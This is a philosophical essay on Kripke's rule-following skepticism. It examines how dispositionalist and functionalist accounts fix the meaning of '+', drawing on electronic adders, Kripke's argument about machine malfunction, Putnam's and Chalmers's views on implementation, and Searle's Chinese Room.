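*Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) argues that Warren's stability condition can't exclude temporal quaddition. A temporal quadder quadds on every prime-numbered attempt at a sum (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and adds on the others. Primes become rarer as numbers grow: they make up 25 of the first 100 numbers but fewer than 8 in every 100 of the first million. So if Jones gives the sum on every attempt, the share of answers that conflict with temporal quaddition approaches zero as the attempts increase. The stability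 condition allows for occasional mistakes, so these conflicts don't rule out temporal quaddition.

Warren could reply that addition fits Jones's answers better, since it fits all of them. But real people occasionally make mistakes, and a function that included those mistakes would fit their answers better than addition does. If Warren chose the function with the closest fit, he would have to count the mistakes as correct answers.

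Berg also asks what counts as interference. People answer differently without oxygen, yet oxygen doesn't interfere with their thinking. Warren appeals here to the conditions in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, so this form of dispositionalism already depends on facts about the past.

Some of Berg's other cases concern words for things. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches may call both "elms", even on a clear day and after any amount of checking. Warren's conditions then imply that "elm" means elm or beech for this speaker, even if the speaker believes that elms and beeches are different trees. One could reply that the speaker is disposed to defer to experts. Berg answers that this puts the standard of correctness outside the speaker and gives up dispositionalism. A functionalist who accepts long-arm roles, as Harman does, could allow an outside standard but would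 still have to explain what the experts mean.

One of Berg's criticisms seems too quick. Warren admits that some errors may occur even in normal situations, and Berg concludes that correctness can't depend on dispositions, because the errors would then violate no standard. But the person's own overwhelming tendency can be the standard. An adder who has an unexplained lapse in a normal situation departs from what they nearly always do, and Warren can call that a mistake without assuming any other.

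### Why should those dispositions count?

Guardo thinks dispositionalism fails even if Warren's conditions pick out dispositions that follow addition exactly, because people also have dispositions that don't. Someone who would say "5" if asked for 68 + 57 while on LSD has that disposition now, when sober. Dispositionalists have to explain why the meaning of "+" depends on what the person would say sober and not on what they would say drugged. Guardo calls this the Privilege Argument and develops it from remarks by Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi.

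The finitude and error problems are supposed to show that dispositionalism gives "+" the wrong meaning. They don't work against a philosopher who is happy to conclude that "+" doesn't mean addition. The Privilege Argument still applies, because even that philosopher must explain why some dispositions fix the meaning of "+" and others don't.

Guardo considers three replies. The simplest is that the sober dispositions count because they give the right answers. But 125 is the right answer only if "+" means addition, and according to the theory "+" means addition only if the sober dispositions are the ones that count.

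A dispositionalist might say instead that the relevant dispositions are the ones people have in ideal conditions. Guardo's objection depends on how we describe those conditions. An ordinary glass would break if struck because of the structure it has now. A diamond cup would break if someone first gave it the structure of glass, but we learn nothing from this about the cup as it is. Similarly, if ideal conditions include a bigger brain, we learn nothing about the person's present dispositions. If they include only a long enough life and plenty of paper and pencils, the person's structure stays the same, as the glass's does, but some people will still make mistakes. A better description might avoid both problems, but our only reason to prefer it to the one with paper and pencils would be that it gives addition as the result, which takes us back to the circular reply.

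The remaining reply appeals to standard conditions, the ones in which we usually speak. Guardo thinks this is the most promising of the three, but it needs Warren's composite dispositions to cover the large numbers. Some people, if asked for a very long sum in standard conditions, would finish it but get it wrong. Guardo asks why the correct answer should depend on small steps that the person would never put together successfully, rather than on the answer they would actually give. He also sees no argument that standard conditions should determine what is correct.

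Guardo says this is no more than we ask of other theories. Neuroscientists who identify general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, with facts about the neocortex have to say what is special about the neocortex, and they can point to patients with brain lesions and to brain imaging. Similarly, identifying water with H2O explains why water, unlike most liquids, becomes less dense as it freezes. A dispositionalist should be able to explain in the same way why 125 is correct.

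Other reductions face this demand too, and they meet it by explaining the facts we started with. A dispositionalist can begin to do the same. People who write "115" late at night cross it out when they check it in the morning, but having once given a different answer when tired doesn't lead them to cross out a "125" they wrote when rested. We can describe this crossing out without mentioning meaning, and it gives us a reason to favour the answers people keep after checking, which are roughly Warren's stable ones. This answers Guardo better than any of the three replies, but it is incomplete, because Smith may also keep "28" after checking, and nobody checks a sum of inaccessible numbers.

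A referee suggested to Guardo that dispositions need only explain what "+" refers to, and that facts about how we ought to use it would follow. In the same way, molecular motion explains why boiling water is hot, and our dislike of burns then explains why we ought not to touch it. Guardo replies that the water's heat is distinct from the reason not to touch it, whereas for "red" to refer to red things just is for it to be correct to apply the word to those things and no others. How strong a norm this involves is disputed, but the Privilege Argument requires only the weak claim that people ought to say "125" if they want to say something true.

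### Asking for less

In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Båve defends dispositionalism by giving up the idea that Blackburn and Warren tried to save, that having the concept of addition requires a disposition to give the sum of any two numbers. Båve thinks it requires only a disposition to do something simple and obvious. Similarly, a person can mean prime by "prime" without being able to tell of every number whether it is prime.

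Båve works this out for the concept "and". Roughly, a person has it if they have some way of joining two propositions that meets this test:

- If they considered inferring either proposition from the joined one, and had no reason that moved them against it, they would infer it immediately.
- If they considered inferring the joined proposition from the two separate ones, and had no such reason, they would infer that immediately too.

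The inferences are so easy that people rarely get them wrong. A philosopher who rejects one because of an unusual theory of logic is moved by a reason against it, and so is not an exception to the test. Neurons sometimes misfire, so Båve requires the conditions to hold only often enough.

Båve suggests a similar inference for addition, from "there are m apples and n pears" to "there are m + n things that are apples or pears." This gives the right result about Smith, which Warren's three conditions could not. Given 19 apples and 19 pears, she would agree that there are 19 + 19 pieces of fruit, so she means addition, and her answer of "28" is a miscalculation.

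The finitude problem is harder to answer. Båve's test concerns what people would infer if they considered the inference, and no one could consider an inference about inaccessible numbers without the kind of enhancement that Boghossian rules out. The same problem arises for "and", since the skeptic can propose a rival meaning that differs only in sentences too long for anyone to consider.

Martin and Heil think people are ready, even now, to treat any two numbers in the same way, and lack only the capacity to take in the larger ones. Boghossian replies that we would still have to say which rule this readiness embodies. To do that, a functionalist has to examine the mechanism that produces a person's answers, and not just the answers the person would give.

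## Can the mechanism inside settle which function is being computed?

Engineers know every part of an electronic adder, which makes it a good test of whether a mechanism can settle what it computes. An eight-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255, in the form of eight binary digits (bits) each, and puts out a third. It consists of eight copies of one small circuit, or cell, with one cell for each column. A cell receives a bit from each number and a carry from the column to its right. Its output depends only on how many of these three are 1s:

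| 1s received | Digit written | Carry passed to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

For 68 + 57, the cells produce the bottom line from the two above it:

> 01000100 (68)
>
> 00111001 (57)
>
> 01111101 (125)

No column contains two 1s, so in this sum no cell passes on a carry.

A machine for the original quus could use the same eight cells, but it would also need a part that compares each input with 57 and a switch that replaces the sum with 5 when either input is 57 or more. Stabler's *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology* (1981) described how to build a machine from a flowchart by wiring together an electronic box for each operation and each test. The flowchart for quus contains a test that the flowchart for addition lacks. A designer could avoid the comparison by storing the answers for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs in a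 table, but the quus machine's table would then contain 5s where the adder's contained sums. Two machines that would respond differently to 68 and 57 in the same conditions must differ physically.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, argues that no physical feature of a computer determines whether it adds or quadds. One of his readers, a former programmer, replied that if we found a calculator on another planet, we could tell whether it adds or quadds by examining its logic gates, and for the original quus this is correct.

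A person's dispositions already excluded the original quus, but a mechanism also helps with the regress of instructions. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, notes that the skeptic can reinterpret even the most basic instructions in a computer program. For example, "scan the symbol" might mean "squan the symbol", where squanning is the same as scanning except that it gives "5" when the symbol is "57". Unlike a written instruction, a circuit runs without an interpreter, and an engineer can check whether a scanner has a part that makes it respond to "57" in a special way. If this settled what the basic operations were, a functionalist could hope to build a great deal on them, because a computer can carry out any computable rule by combining a few such operations.

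### The missing ninth column

The skeptic will turn to the redefined quus, which differs from addition only for enormous numbers. A functionalist may reply that the adder contains nothing that checks for enormous numbers. That is true, but it doesn't contain a ninth cell either. If we put in 200 and 100, the full sum needs nine digits:

> 11001000 (200)
>
> 01100100 (100)
>
> 100101100 (300)

The machine has no place for the leftmost 1, so it outputs 00101100, which is 44. Engineers call this overflow. The machine always outputs the sum modulo 256, which means it subtracts 256 from any sum of 256 or more, much as a clock goes from 12 back to 1.

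The machine accepts 65,536 pairs of numbers, and 32,640 of them have a sum of 256 or more. If it computes addition, it gets almost half of its answers wrong even though no part is faulty, whereas it makes no mistakes if it computes addition modulo 256. We can say that it adds only if we count overflow as an error, and nothing in the circuit requires us to do so.

Engineers can connect the last carry to a warning light, or treat it as a ninth digit so that the machine gives 300. With the ninth digit, the machine adds all numbers up to 255 correctly, but it accepts no larger ones. Extra cells raise the limit without removing it. A circuit of any size fits both addition and every function that matches addition up to the circuit's limit and differs beyond it. The circuit has no part that checks for enormous numbers, but this doesn't favour addition, because the circuit also lacks the columns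 needed to add them.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, holds that a system's internal organization determines which function it actually computes, but that to miscompute is to violate a norm, which the internal organization doesn't supply. The eight-bit machine actually computes addition modulo 256, given the usual reading of its voltages as 0s and 1s, which the skeptic can also question. The answer 44 is a miscomputation only if some norm requires the machine to add. Piccinini, whose theory Tucker adapts, builds the norm into the computation by appealing to what a mechanism is for. *The Importance of Miscomputation*, a blog post defending that theory, distinguishes malfunctions from mistakes made by a machine's designer, programmer or user. By that standard, 44 is probably the result of a user's mistake in choosing too small a machine.

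Tucker's distinction gives functionalists part of what they need. The mechanism settles what the machine does with every input it can take. But the extensionality condition is about which answers are correct, including answers the machine can't give.

### Kripke on ideal and real machines

Kripke turned limits like these into an argument against functionalism. In a long footnote in his 1982 book, he discusses ideal and real machines and suggests, without going into detail, that the same points apply to functionalism. He gave the details in a 1984 lecture in Austria, speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of the lecture.

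Suppose you multiply 13 by 14 in your head and answer 182. According to machine-state functionalism, you were multiplying because your brain was running a certain kind of subprogram. Kripke objects that this subprogram can't be one that gives the product of any two numbers. A brain has limited storage, so he compares it to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which can add but cannot multiply.

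An automaton needs only two states to add, one for a carry and one for no carry. It can use a single cell and take in the columns one at a time from the right. Nothing in this design limits how long the numbers can be.

Multiplication is different, because an automaton will get some products wrong however many states it has. Suppose an automaton takes in 1,000 and 1,000 column by column from the right, and writes one digit of the product at each step. After the column with the two 1s it receives only blanks, but it still has to write two more 0s and then a 1. For larger powers of ten, it has to write more 0s before the 1. An automaton with k states that receives only blanks must return to an earlier state within k steps, and then it repeats itself. If it has written only 0s up to that point, it will write 0s for ever, so it will never write the 1 that completes the product.

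This contrast weakens one of Boghossian's objections to dispositionalism, that a person would need a different brain to add inaccessible numbers. If somebody showed you the columns one at a time, you would need a much longer life to add them, but you would never have to remember more than a carry. You would need a bigger brain to multiply such numbers in your head, though.

A functionalist could compare the brain to a Turing machine instead, since a Turing machine has unlimited storage and can multiply. Kripke answers that what we call a Turing machine is really an abstract program. Whatever carries out the program is a physical object, which will sometimes malfunction and will eventually break down for good. It will therefore give the product for only some pairs of numbers, and other functions match multiplication for all of those pairs. Burgess calls one of them "nultiplication":

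> x nultiplied by y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N
>
> x nultiplied by y = 0, otherwise

Here N is a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. The skeptic can ask what makes a person or a machine multiply rather than nultiply.

Kripke argues that we can't establish that a machine is multiplying by saying it would give the product of any two numbers if it never malfunctioned. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics doesn't describe what objects are supposed to do. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. The same machine can be malfunctioning as an implementation of a program for multiplying and working properly as an implementation of a program for nultiplying. Both may be physical facts about the machine, but they don't determine which program we should judge it by.

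Suppose someone cuts the wire that takes the carry from the adder's fourth cell to its fifth. The machine still gives 125 for 68 + 57, which involves no carrying, but it now gives 0 for 8 + 8. Most of us would call it a broken adder, but some processors block carries between groups of columns on purpose, so that one circuit can add several small numbers side by side. In such a processor, the gap in the wire would be correct and reconnecting it would be a fault. Another of Feser's readers gives the example of a fuse, which engineers design to blow.

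If a machine was built in a factory, we can find out what its designers intended it to compute. Kripke asks us to imagine a machine that fell from the sky, because nobody has told us what our brains are meant to compute.

### A circle, or a choice?

*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) defends Kripke and presents the problem as a circle. To know which function a machine computes, we have to idealize its behaviour by ignoring its breakdowns, but to know which events are breakdowns, we must already know which function it computes. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner applies the argument to ordinary computers and warns that we may never know what they are.

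Buechner overstates the problem in claiming that, unless we idealize, a machine might be computing any function. To say that the eight-bit adder computes the original quus function, we would have to say that it malfunctions on about 95 percent of its possible inputs, and in the same way every time. We could rule out such interpretations by choosing the function that requires the fewest malfunctions. But the eight-bit machine would then compute addition modulo 256 rather than addition, and multiplication would tie with nultiplication for any machine that never receives a number as large as N.

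Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, tries to avoid the circularity by arguing that the standard account of computing a function needs only a "very minor and natural elaboration" to avoid Kripke's criticisms. His 1981 thesis, finished before Kripke's book appeared, contains a version of this account. On that version, a physical system is an adding machine if we can pair its states with numerals so that, by physical law, whenever the system is in the states for two numbers in certain physically possible circumstances, it goes into the state for their sum.

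Without the appeal to laws, a rock could count as having performed any past calculation, because someone could pair the positions of its atoms with the calculation's steps. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the usual reply that a system implements multiplication only if it would have given the right output for every possible input, not just matched 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion. No real machine meets this condition without some idealization, so a functionalist has to find one that doesn't already assume which function the machine computes.

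Stabler shows in the thesis that physical terms can be enough to describe the circumstances. He treats the Sun and Mars as a computer that calculates the force of gravity as Mars moves away from the Sun. It does this as long as no other significant forces act on it, a condition we can state without any idea of what a planet is supposed to compute.

*A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz, 2026) describes an even simpler example from the 1987 paper. When n pulses of voltage enter a wire, n pulses come out the other end. If n pulses stand for the number n, the wire computes the identity function, which gives back whatever number it receives. Physical laws guarantee this result as long as nothing interferes and the wire operates normally.

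Ramos-Díaz then supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and that nothing comes out if more than ten go in. Its behaviour now also fits "quidentity", a function that returns n for any n up to ten and 0 for anything larger. People on Twin Earth might use the wire to compute quidentity and consider it an excellent device. Physics may explain why the wire stops at ten, for instance because it overheats, but it doesn't settle whether stopping there is a failure. Ramos-Díaz concludes that, in setting conditions of normal operation, Stabler already assumes that the wire is supposed to compute identity.

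Stabler has a good answer to this charge of circularity. Suppose that every pulse gets through if the wire stays below a certain temperature. We can state this law without mentioning identity, and it covers eleven pulses as well as three. So the wire computes identity in physical circumstances where something keeps it cool, and quidentity in those where nothing does. The 1981 account requires only that there be *some* suitable circumstances, so it implies that the wire computes both functions. Stabler avoids the circularity, but we still have to choose between the two sets of circumstances, and Guardo asks in the Privilege Argument what could justify that choice.

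An engineer can accept a wire that computes one function when cool and another when hot, but a theory of meaning can't allow this, because the same answer would then be both correct and incorrect.

The mechanism gives some reason to prefer one idealization when a machine wears out. The two-state adder has no part that counts columns, so it could compute the redefined quus only if the wear on its parts served as the counter. But wear doesn't depend only on the input. A machine that broke yesterday gives no answer to 2 + 2 today, which is as wrong for quus as it is for plus. The skeptic therefore has to ignore some breakdowns too, and separating the adding from the wear is more natural than treating some of the wear as part of a computation. This reason doesn't apply to overflow, or to a wire that always stops at ten pulses, because those limits depend only on the input and fit the deviant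 functions without any idealization.

Ramos-Díaz draws the much stronger conclusion that people's capacity for logic and mathematics goes beyond anything physical. He argues that if physical facts exclude neither identity nor quidentity, a physical device would have to compute both at once, which is contradictory. But a device might compute neither, as he says elsewhere in the paper, or only the limited function that the two share. He also takes it as evident that people follow definite rules, which is what Kripke's skeptic asks us to prove.

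*Computational Implementation* (2016) avoids the circle by giving up the search for non-circular conditions and treating "this system realizes that computation" as a basic notion. This may be reasonable in computer science, where people use the notion successfully without a definition. It is less helpful to a functionalist who wants a reductive account of content. If it is a basic fact that a brain realizes addition and not quaddition, the functionalist has come close to accepting the primitive fact of meaning addition by "plus" that Kripke's skeptic rejected.

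### Causal roles without programs

Kripke thought his argument would also work against Lewis's version of functionalism. Burgess cannot see how it would, and asks what the gap between ideal and real machines has to do with a theory that doesn't mention machines.

For many mental states, the mechanism inside seems to have very little to do with which function is being computed. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes implementation as a bridge between the theory of computation and the theory of physical systems. Lewis's theory doesn't need this bridge because it describes causes and effects from the start. Rain can tend to make you believe that it is raining even if you are sometimes too distracted to notice it. We only have to know what usually happens, not what an ideal version of you would do.

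The problem returns with the content of "+". Suppose the theory includes two statements:

- People who mean addition by "+" tend to answer with the sum.
- People who mean the redefined quus by "+" tend to answer with the result of quadding.

If "tend to" covers only questions that people can take in, the finitude problem returns, and you fit both statements. If it covers every pair of numbers, the functionalist has to say what you would have answered to questions that are too long for you, which is like saying what a machine would do if it never broke down. The statement we apply determines whether your silence on those questions is an exception to be ignored, just as the program we have in mind determines whether a machine is malfunctioning.

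So Burgess is right that Kripke's argument doesn't threaten causal-role functionalism as a whole. It applies where a role has to cover cases the person can't reach. Arithmetic is the clearest example, but everyday words like "horse" have such cases too.

Psychofunctionalists can include facts about the mechanism in the functional role, and this helps with calculations that a person could carry out. Smith, who answers "28" to 19 + 19, may never have acquired a procedure for carrying, or may have one that something regularly blocks. Psychologists could look for this difference even if her answers were the same either way, and finding a blocked procedure would give us a reason to call "28" a slip that we wouldn't have if she had never acquired one. But they would have to identify something in Smith's brain as a procedure for carrying a *digit*, which assumes that her brain states already stand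 for numbers.

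## Can a system's internal structure settle what its states are about?

We could know how every part of a machine affects every other part, even in circumstances that never arise, and still not know which numbers its states stand for. Kripke's argument about malfunction depended on which program we judge a machine by. Burgess notes that we also need a way to match the machine's physical states to the program, but sets this aside for simplicity. The matching raises a separate problem.

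### One circuit, two readings

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, illustrate the problem with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. Every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. What the gate computes depends on which voltage means "true":

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means true | If low means true |
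|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

On the first reading, the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. On the second, it computes OR, because one true input is enough to make the output true. Measuring the gate gives no reason to prefer either reading, since both describe the same voltages.

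A four-bit adder has the same problem. It works like the eight-bit adder but has only four cells. The rightmost cell has no column to its right, so engineers hold its carry input at a low voltage. Here is one addition on both readings:

| | High means 1 | Low means 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0011 (3) | 1100 (12) |
| Second input | 0101 (5) | 1010 (10) |
| Output | 1000 (8) | 0111 (7) |

On the second reading the machine computes x + y + 1 modulo 16. In this case 12 + 10 + 1 is 23, and taking away 16 leaves 7. The formula holds for all 256 pairs of inputs. Swapping the labels turns each number n into 15 − n, so inputs of x and y on the second reading are 15 − x and 15 − y on the first. The machine adds these to get 30 − x − y, and swapping the labels back gives:

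> 15 − (30 − x − y) = x + y − 15

This differs from x + y + 1 by exactly 16, so the two are equal modulo 16.

The extra 1 comes from the wire that engineers hold low, which carries a 1 on the swapped reading. Each cell still adds three bits, because its table of outputs is the same on both readings. Functions whose tables stay the same under the swap are called self-dual, and Fresco and colleagues show that they become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Among functions whose inputs and output are each true or false, a quarter of those with two inputs are self-dual, but only one in 65,536 of those with five.

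Even a self-dual function leaves open what a circuit's states stand for. A circuit that turns high voltage into low and low into high computes "not" whether high means true or false, so knowing that it computes "not" doesn't tell us which of the two high means.

We can relabel a machine without swapping two labels. Fresco and colleagues also describe a box that adds voltages, so that inputs of 2 and 3 volts produce 5 volts. The box computes 2 + 3 = 5 if n volts stand for the number n, and 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 if n volts stand for 10 to the power n. They argue that a neuron locusts use to detect approaching objects is open to both readings too.

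In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use the title phrase for cases where a system could be computing any of several functions and no fact decides which. The redefined quus relied on questions that a person or machine could never reach, but relabelling works on every question the machine can answer, so it would apply even to a machine with no limits.

### Does a rock compute everything?

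Hilary Putnam, who had introduced machine-state functionalism, later argued that we can relabel almost anything as almost any computer. His *Representation and Reality* (1988) contains a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. Chalmers explains the proof with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

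1. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals, and call the rock's physical states during them s1 to s7. Radiation keeps altering the rock in tiny ways, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
2. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B.
3. Define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. Let a stand for A and b for B. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires.

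The same method works for any other automaton of this kind. If running the right one were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds. Putnam did not fully extend the result to automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't respond to questions. But he argued that anything with the right outward behaviour would implement every automaton that produces that behaviour. Functionalism would then amount to the behaviourism it had replaced.

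Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from state a to state b however it got into a, but a slight change in its surroundings at 12:03 might have sent it into some other state. The rock would also need states that correspond to the parts of the automaton that this run didn't use.

This requirement is easy to meet. Chalmers proves that the rock implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. If a device also keeps a record of its inputs, a similar problem arises for automata with inputs. For example, a device that always outputs 0 would count as one that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case.

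Chalmers therefore adds a condition about a system's parts. A computer's state is usually a combination of many smaller states, such as the contents of its memory cells. Chalmers requires each smaller state to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each region to change in the right way given the states of the others. For Putnam's method to meet this condition, every part would have to record the previous state of every other part. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times as large. No rock comes close to having this structure, but Chalmers admits that a system built this way would satisfy his definition, and he thinks the definition needs a further clause to exclude it.

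Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* defends a weaker form of Putnam's result against this reply. It seems odd that blocking an unused connection could change someone's conscious experience, which is one reason to doubt the reply. Chalmers credits this objection to Tim Maudlin. Whatever we say about experience, a theory of meaning can't ignore unused connections, because the difference between a machine that adds and one that quadds may lie in one of them.

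Chalmers convincingly answers the claim that everything computes everything, but both readings of the four-bit adder meet his conditions. Its cells occupy separate regions, and on either reading it would give the right output for every pair of inputs. His definition requires only that *some* suitable matching exist between physical and formal states, and the adder has two such matchings.

Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton. He considers this harmless because whether a system implements a particular automaton is still an objective question. This is reasonable for computation, but it doesn't work for content. If one correct matching makes a state stand for 3 and another makes it stand for 12, the matchings haven't given the state determinate content.

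### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had already argued that running a program could not give symbols a meaning. He was responding to claims about a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether the man ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story doesn't include this. Schank's program could also give this answer, using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers said it understood the story.

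Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by shape and specify which ones to hand out in response to others. Unknown to Searle, the writing consists of background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands out are answers. With good enough rules, the answers could be as good as a native speaker's, but Searle would not understand a word. A computer following the same rules has nothing that Searle lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

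Searle's general point is that syntax, the handling of symbols according to their shape, is not sufficient for semantics, the symbols' meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Schank's approach as a form of conceptual role semantics, so Searle's argument bears directly on theories like Block's.

Block was one of the first to make the systems reply. On this view, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and the whole system, not Searle himself, understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

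Chalmers answers that one computer can run two independent programs, and one brain could likewise support two systems, only one of which is the English speaker we call Searle. Searle objects that the second system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", whereas the English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

A system can have abilities that its parts lack, so Searle hasn't shown that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but his opponents haven't shown that the system does. Relabelling the symbols gives Searle a better argument than the one about what he would notice in the room. If all we know about a symbol is how the rules relate it to other symbols, it could stand for anything that fits the same pattern of relations, so nothing in the pattern makes it stand for hamburgers in particular.

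### Are the symbols there at all?

Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argues that he had conceded too much by assuming that a computer at least has a syntax. The machine contains only voltages that people treat as 0s and 1s, and he concludes that syntax is not part of physics. Something is a computer only relative to someone who assigns symbols to its states, whereas its physical effects are enough to make something a thermostat. He suggests that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the structure of the program.

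Chalmers's conditions rule out the wall. Searle had already allowed that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude such cases, but he held that the symbols would still depend on an observer. A natural object might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one.

Daniel Dennett and others hoped to do without an observer by breaking a task into simpler ones. A machine can multiply 6 by 8 by repeated addition, add by operating on binary digits, and operate on binary digits by flipping switches, which takes no intelligence. Searle objects that even at the lowest level, somebody has to interpret the switches' positions as 0s and 1s. The example of the gate that computes either AND or OR supports his objection.

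But Searle also grants that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched the running of a text editor. The pattern would exist whether or not anyone noticed it. Functionalists such as Lewis, who define mental states by their causes and effects, need nothing more to say that the brain is organized in a certain way. On this approach a belief, like a thermostat, is defined by what it does, so it doesn't matter whether the brain contains symbols in Searle's sense. The functionalist still needs to connect the pattern to the things that beliefs are about.

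### Connections to the world

A long-arm role, of the kind that distinguishes our thoughts about water from those on Twin Earth, could supply the connection. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a gate that controls a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. The gate's output is high if either input is high. In one arrangement, a high voltage from a sensor indicates pressure, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. In the other, a low voltage indicates pressure, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. Although the gate is the same, we would explain the first arm's movements by saying that it computes OR, and the second's by saying that it computes AND.

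Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent decides between the two. If so, a functionalist who wants a reductive account faces a problem, since they would need content to identify the computation that was supposed to explain content. Frances Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the deciding facts are causal facts about which voltages reach the gate when something presses on the sensors. We can state these facts without mentioning representation, and Egan regards content as only a gloss on them. A functionalist can make the stronger claim that a high voltage in the first arm means pressure because pressure causes it and the arm responds accordingly.

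Some of Searle's critics made a similar proposal, which he calls the robot reply. They suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would depend on what was in front of it and would affect what it did. Searle makes two objections:

- Anyone who gives this reply has conceded that thinking is more than the manipulation of symbols.
- Searle could take the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols would come from the camera and others would move the limbs, but he would know neither this nor what any of the symbols meant.

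The first objection works against someone who thinks a program is enough for a mind, but not against Harman or Block, who already include relations to the world in their accounts of meaning. The second has the same weakness as Searle's answer to the systems reply. The robot and its surroundings determine whether a symbol depends on hamburgers, even if the person shuffling the symbols is unaware of the connection.

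But connections to the world don't remove every rival reading. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, discuss a circuit with three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The output controls an arm, which swings less than 45 degrees, between 45 and 90, or more than 90. If we count medium as low, and a medium swing as no movement, the circuit computes AND. If we count medium as high, it computes OR. No amount of watching the sensors and the arm would show which grouping is right.

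Piccinini, whose view Fresco and colleagues discuss, would say that the circuit computes a function with three values, because that description uses every distinction the circuit makes. This is a sensible answer for the circuit, but Fresco and colleagues point out that systems don't always use all the distinctions available to them. They imagine plankton that drift in the dark, move sideways in dim light and swim upward in bright light. If swimming upward helps them find food near the surface, the difference that matters is between bright light and anything less. If any movement helps them get away from competitors, the difference that matters is between some light and none. To choose between these, we have to ask what the behaviour does for the plankton, not just what causes it.

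A state also has causes at different distances, and a functionalist has to say which of them it is about. The same paper traces activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, to a nearby bear, a large shape in view, light-sensitive cells in the eye and activity in the visual cortex. One reasonable suggestion is that the amygdala activity is about the bear, if the sound or smell of a bear would have produced the same state by a different route. But if a brain area responded only to sight, we would not have this reason for choosing the bear over the shape.

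### Connections to numbers

Sensors can respond to groups of things, though not to numbers themselves. Suppose we connect the four-bit adder to two turnstiles that count people, and to a machine that hands out tickets. Three people go through one turnstile, five go through the other, and eight tickets come out. Reading the adder as receiving 12 and 10 and producing 7 now fits neither the people nor the tickets. Likewise, the box that adds voltages is adding numbers of people if its sensors put out one volt per person, and multiplying them if each voltage is the logarithm of the number of people. To interpret the locust's neuron, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf recommend looking at the structures next to it.

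People have similar connections. They say "three" when they count three apples, and hand over three when someone asks for three. These connections rule out a reading on which "3" applies to groups of twelve.

A system's internal structure doesn't rule out every relabelling of its states. Suppose each numeral stands for twice the number we think it does, so "3" stands for 6, "5" for 10 and "8" for 16. The sentence "3 + 5 = 8" is still true, because 6 + 10 = 16. Counting doesn't rule this out either, because "the number of apples" could also mean twice the number of apples. "The number of apples is 3" would then be true whenever there are three apples. Counting connects the numeral "3" with groups of three things, but it doesn't settle whether the numeral names 3 or 6.

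This matters less than it may seem. Some philosophers of mathematics think that a number is only a position in a structure. If they are right, there may be nothing further to settle. The doubled reading also doesn't help Kripke's skeptic, because it never changes which answer is correct. On that reading, "68 + 57 = 125" means that 136 + 114 = 250, which is true, and "68 + 57 = 5" means that 136 + 114 = 10, which is false.

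A functionalist can therefore combine counting, which connects the small numerals with groups of things, with inferences such as those using the two equations for addition, which extend the system from there. Other abstract contents could depend on similar links. No sensor detects prime numbers, but a person can find out that seven apples can't be arranged in equal rows of more than one apple, except as a single row, and can reason from cases like this to numbers that nobody has counted.

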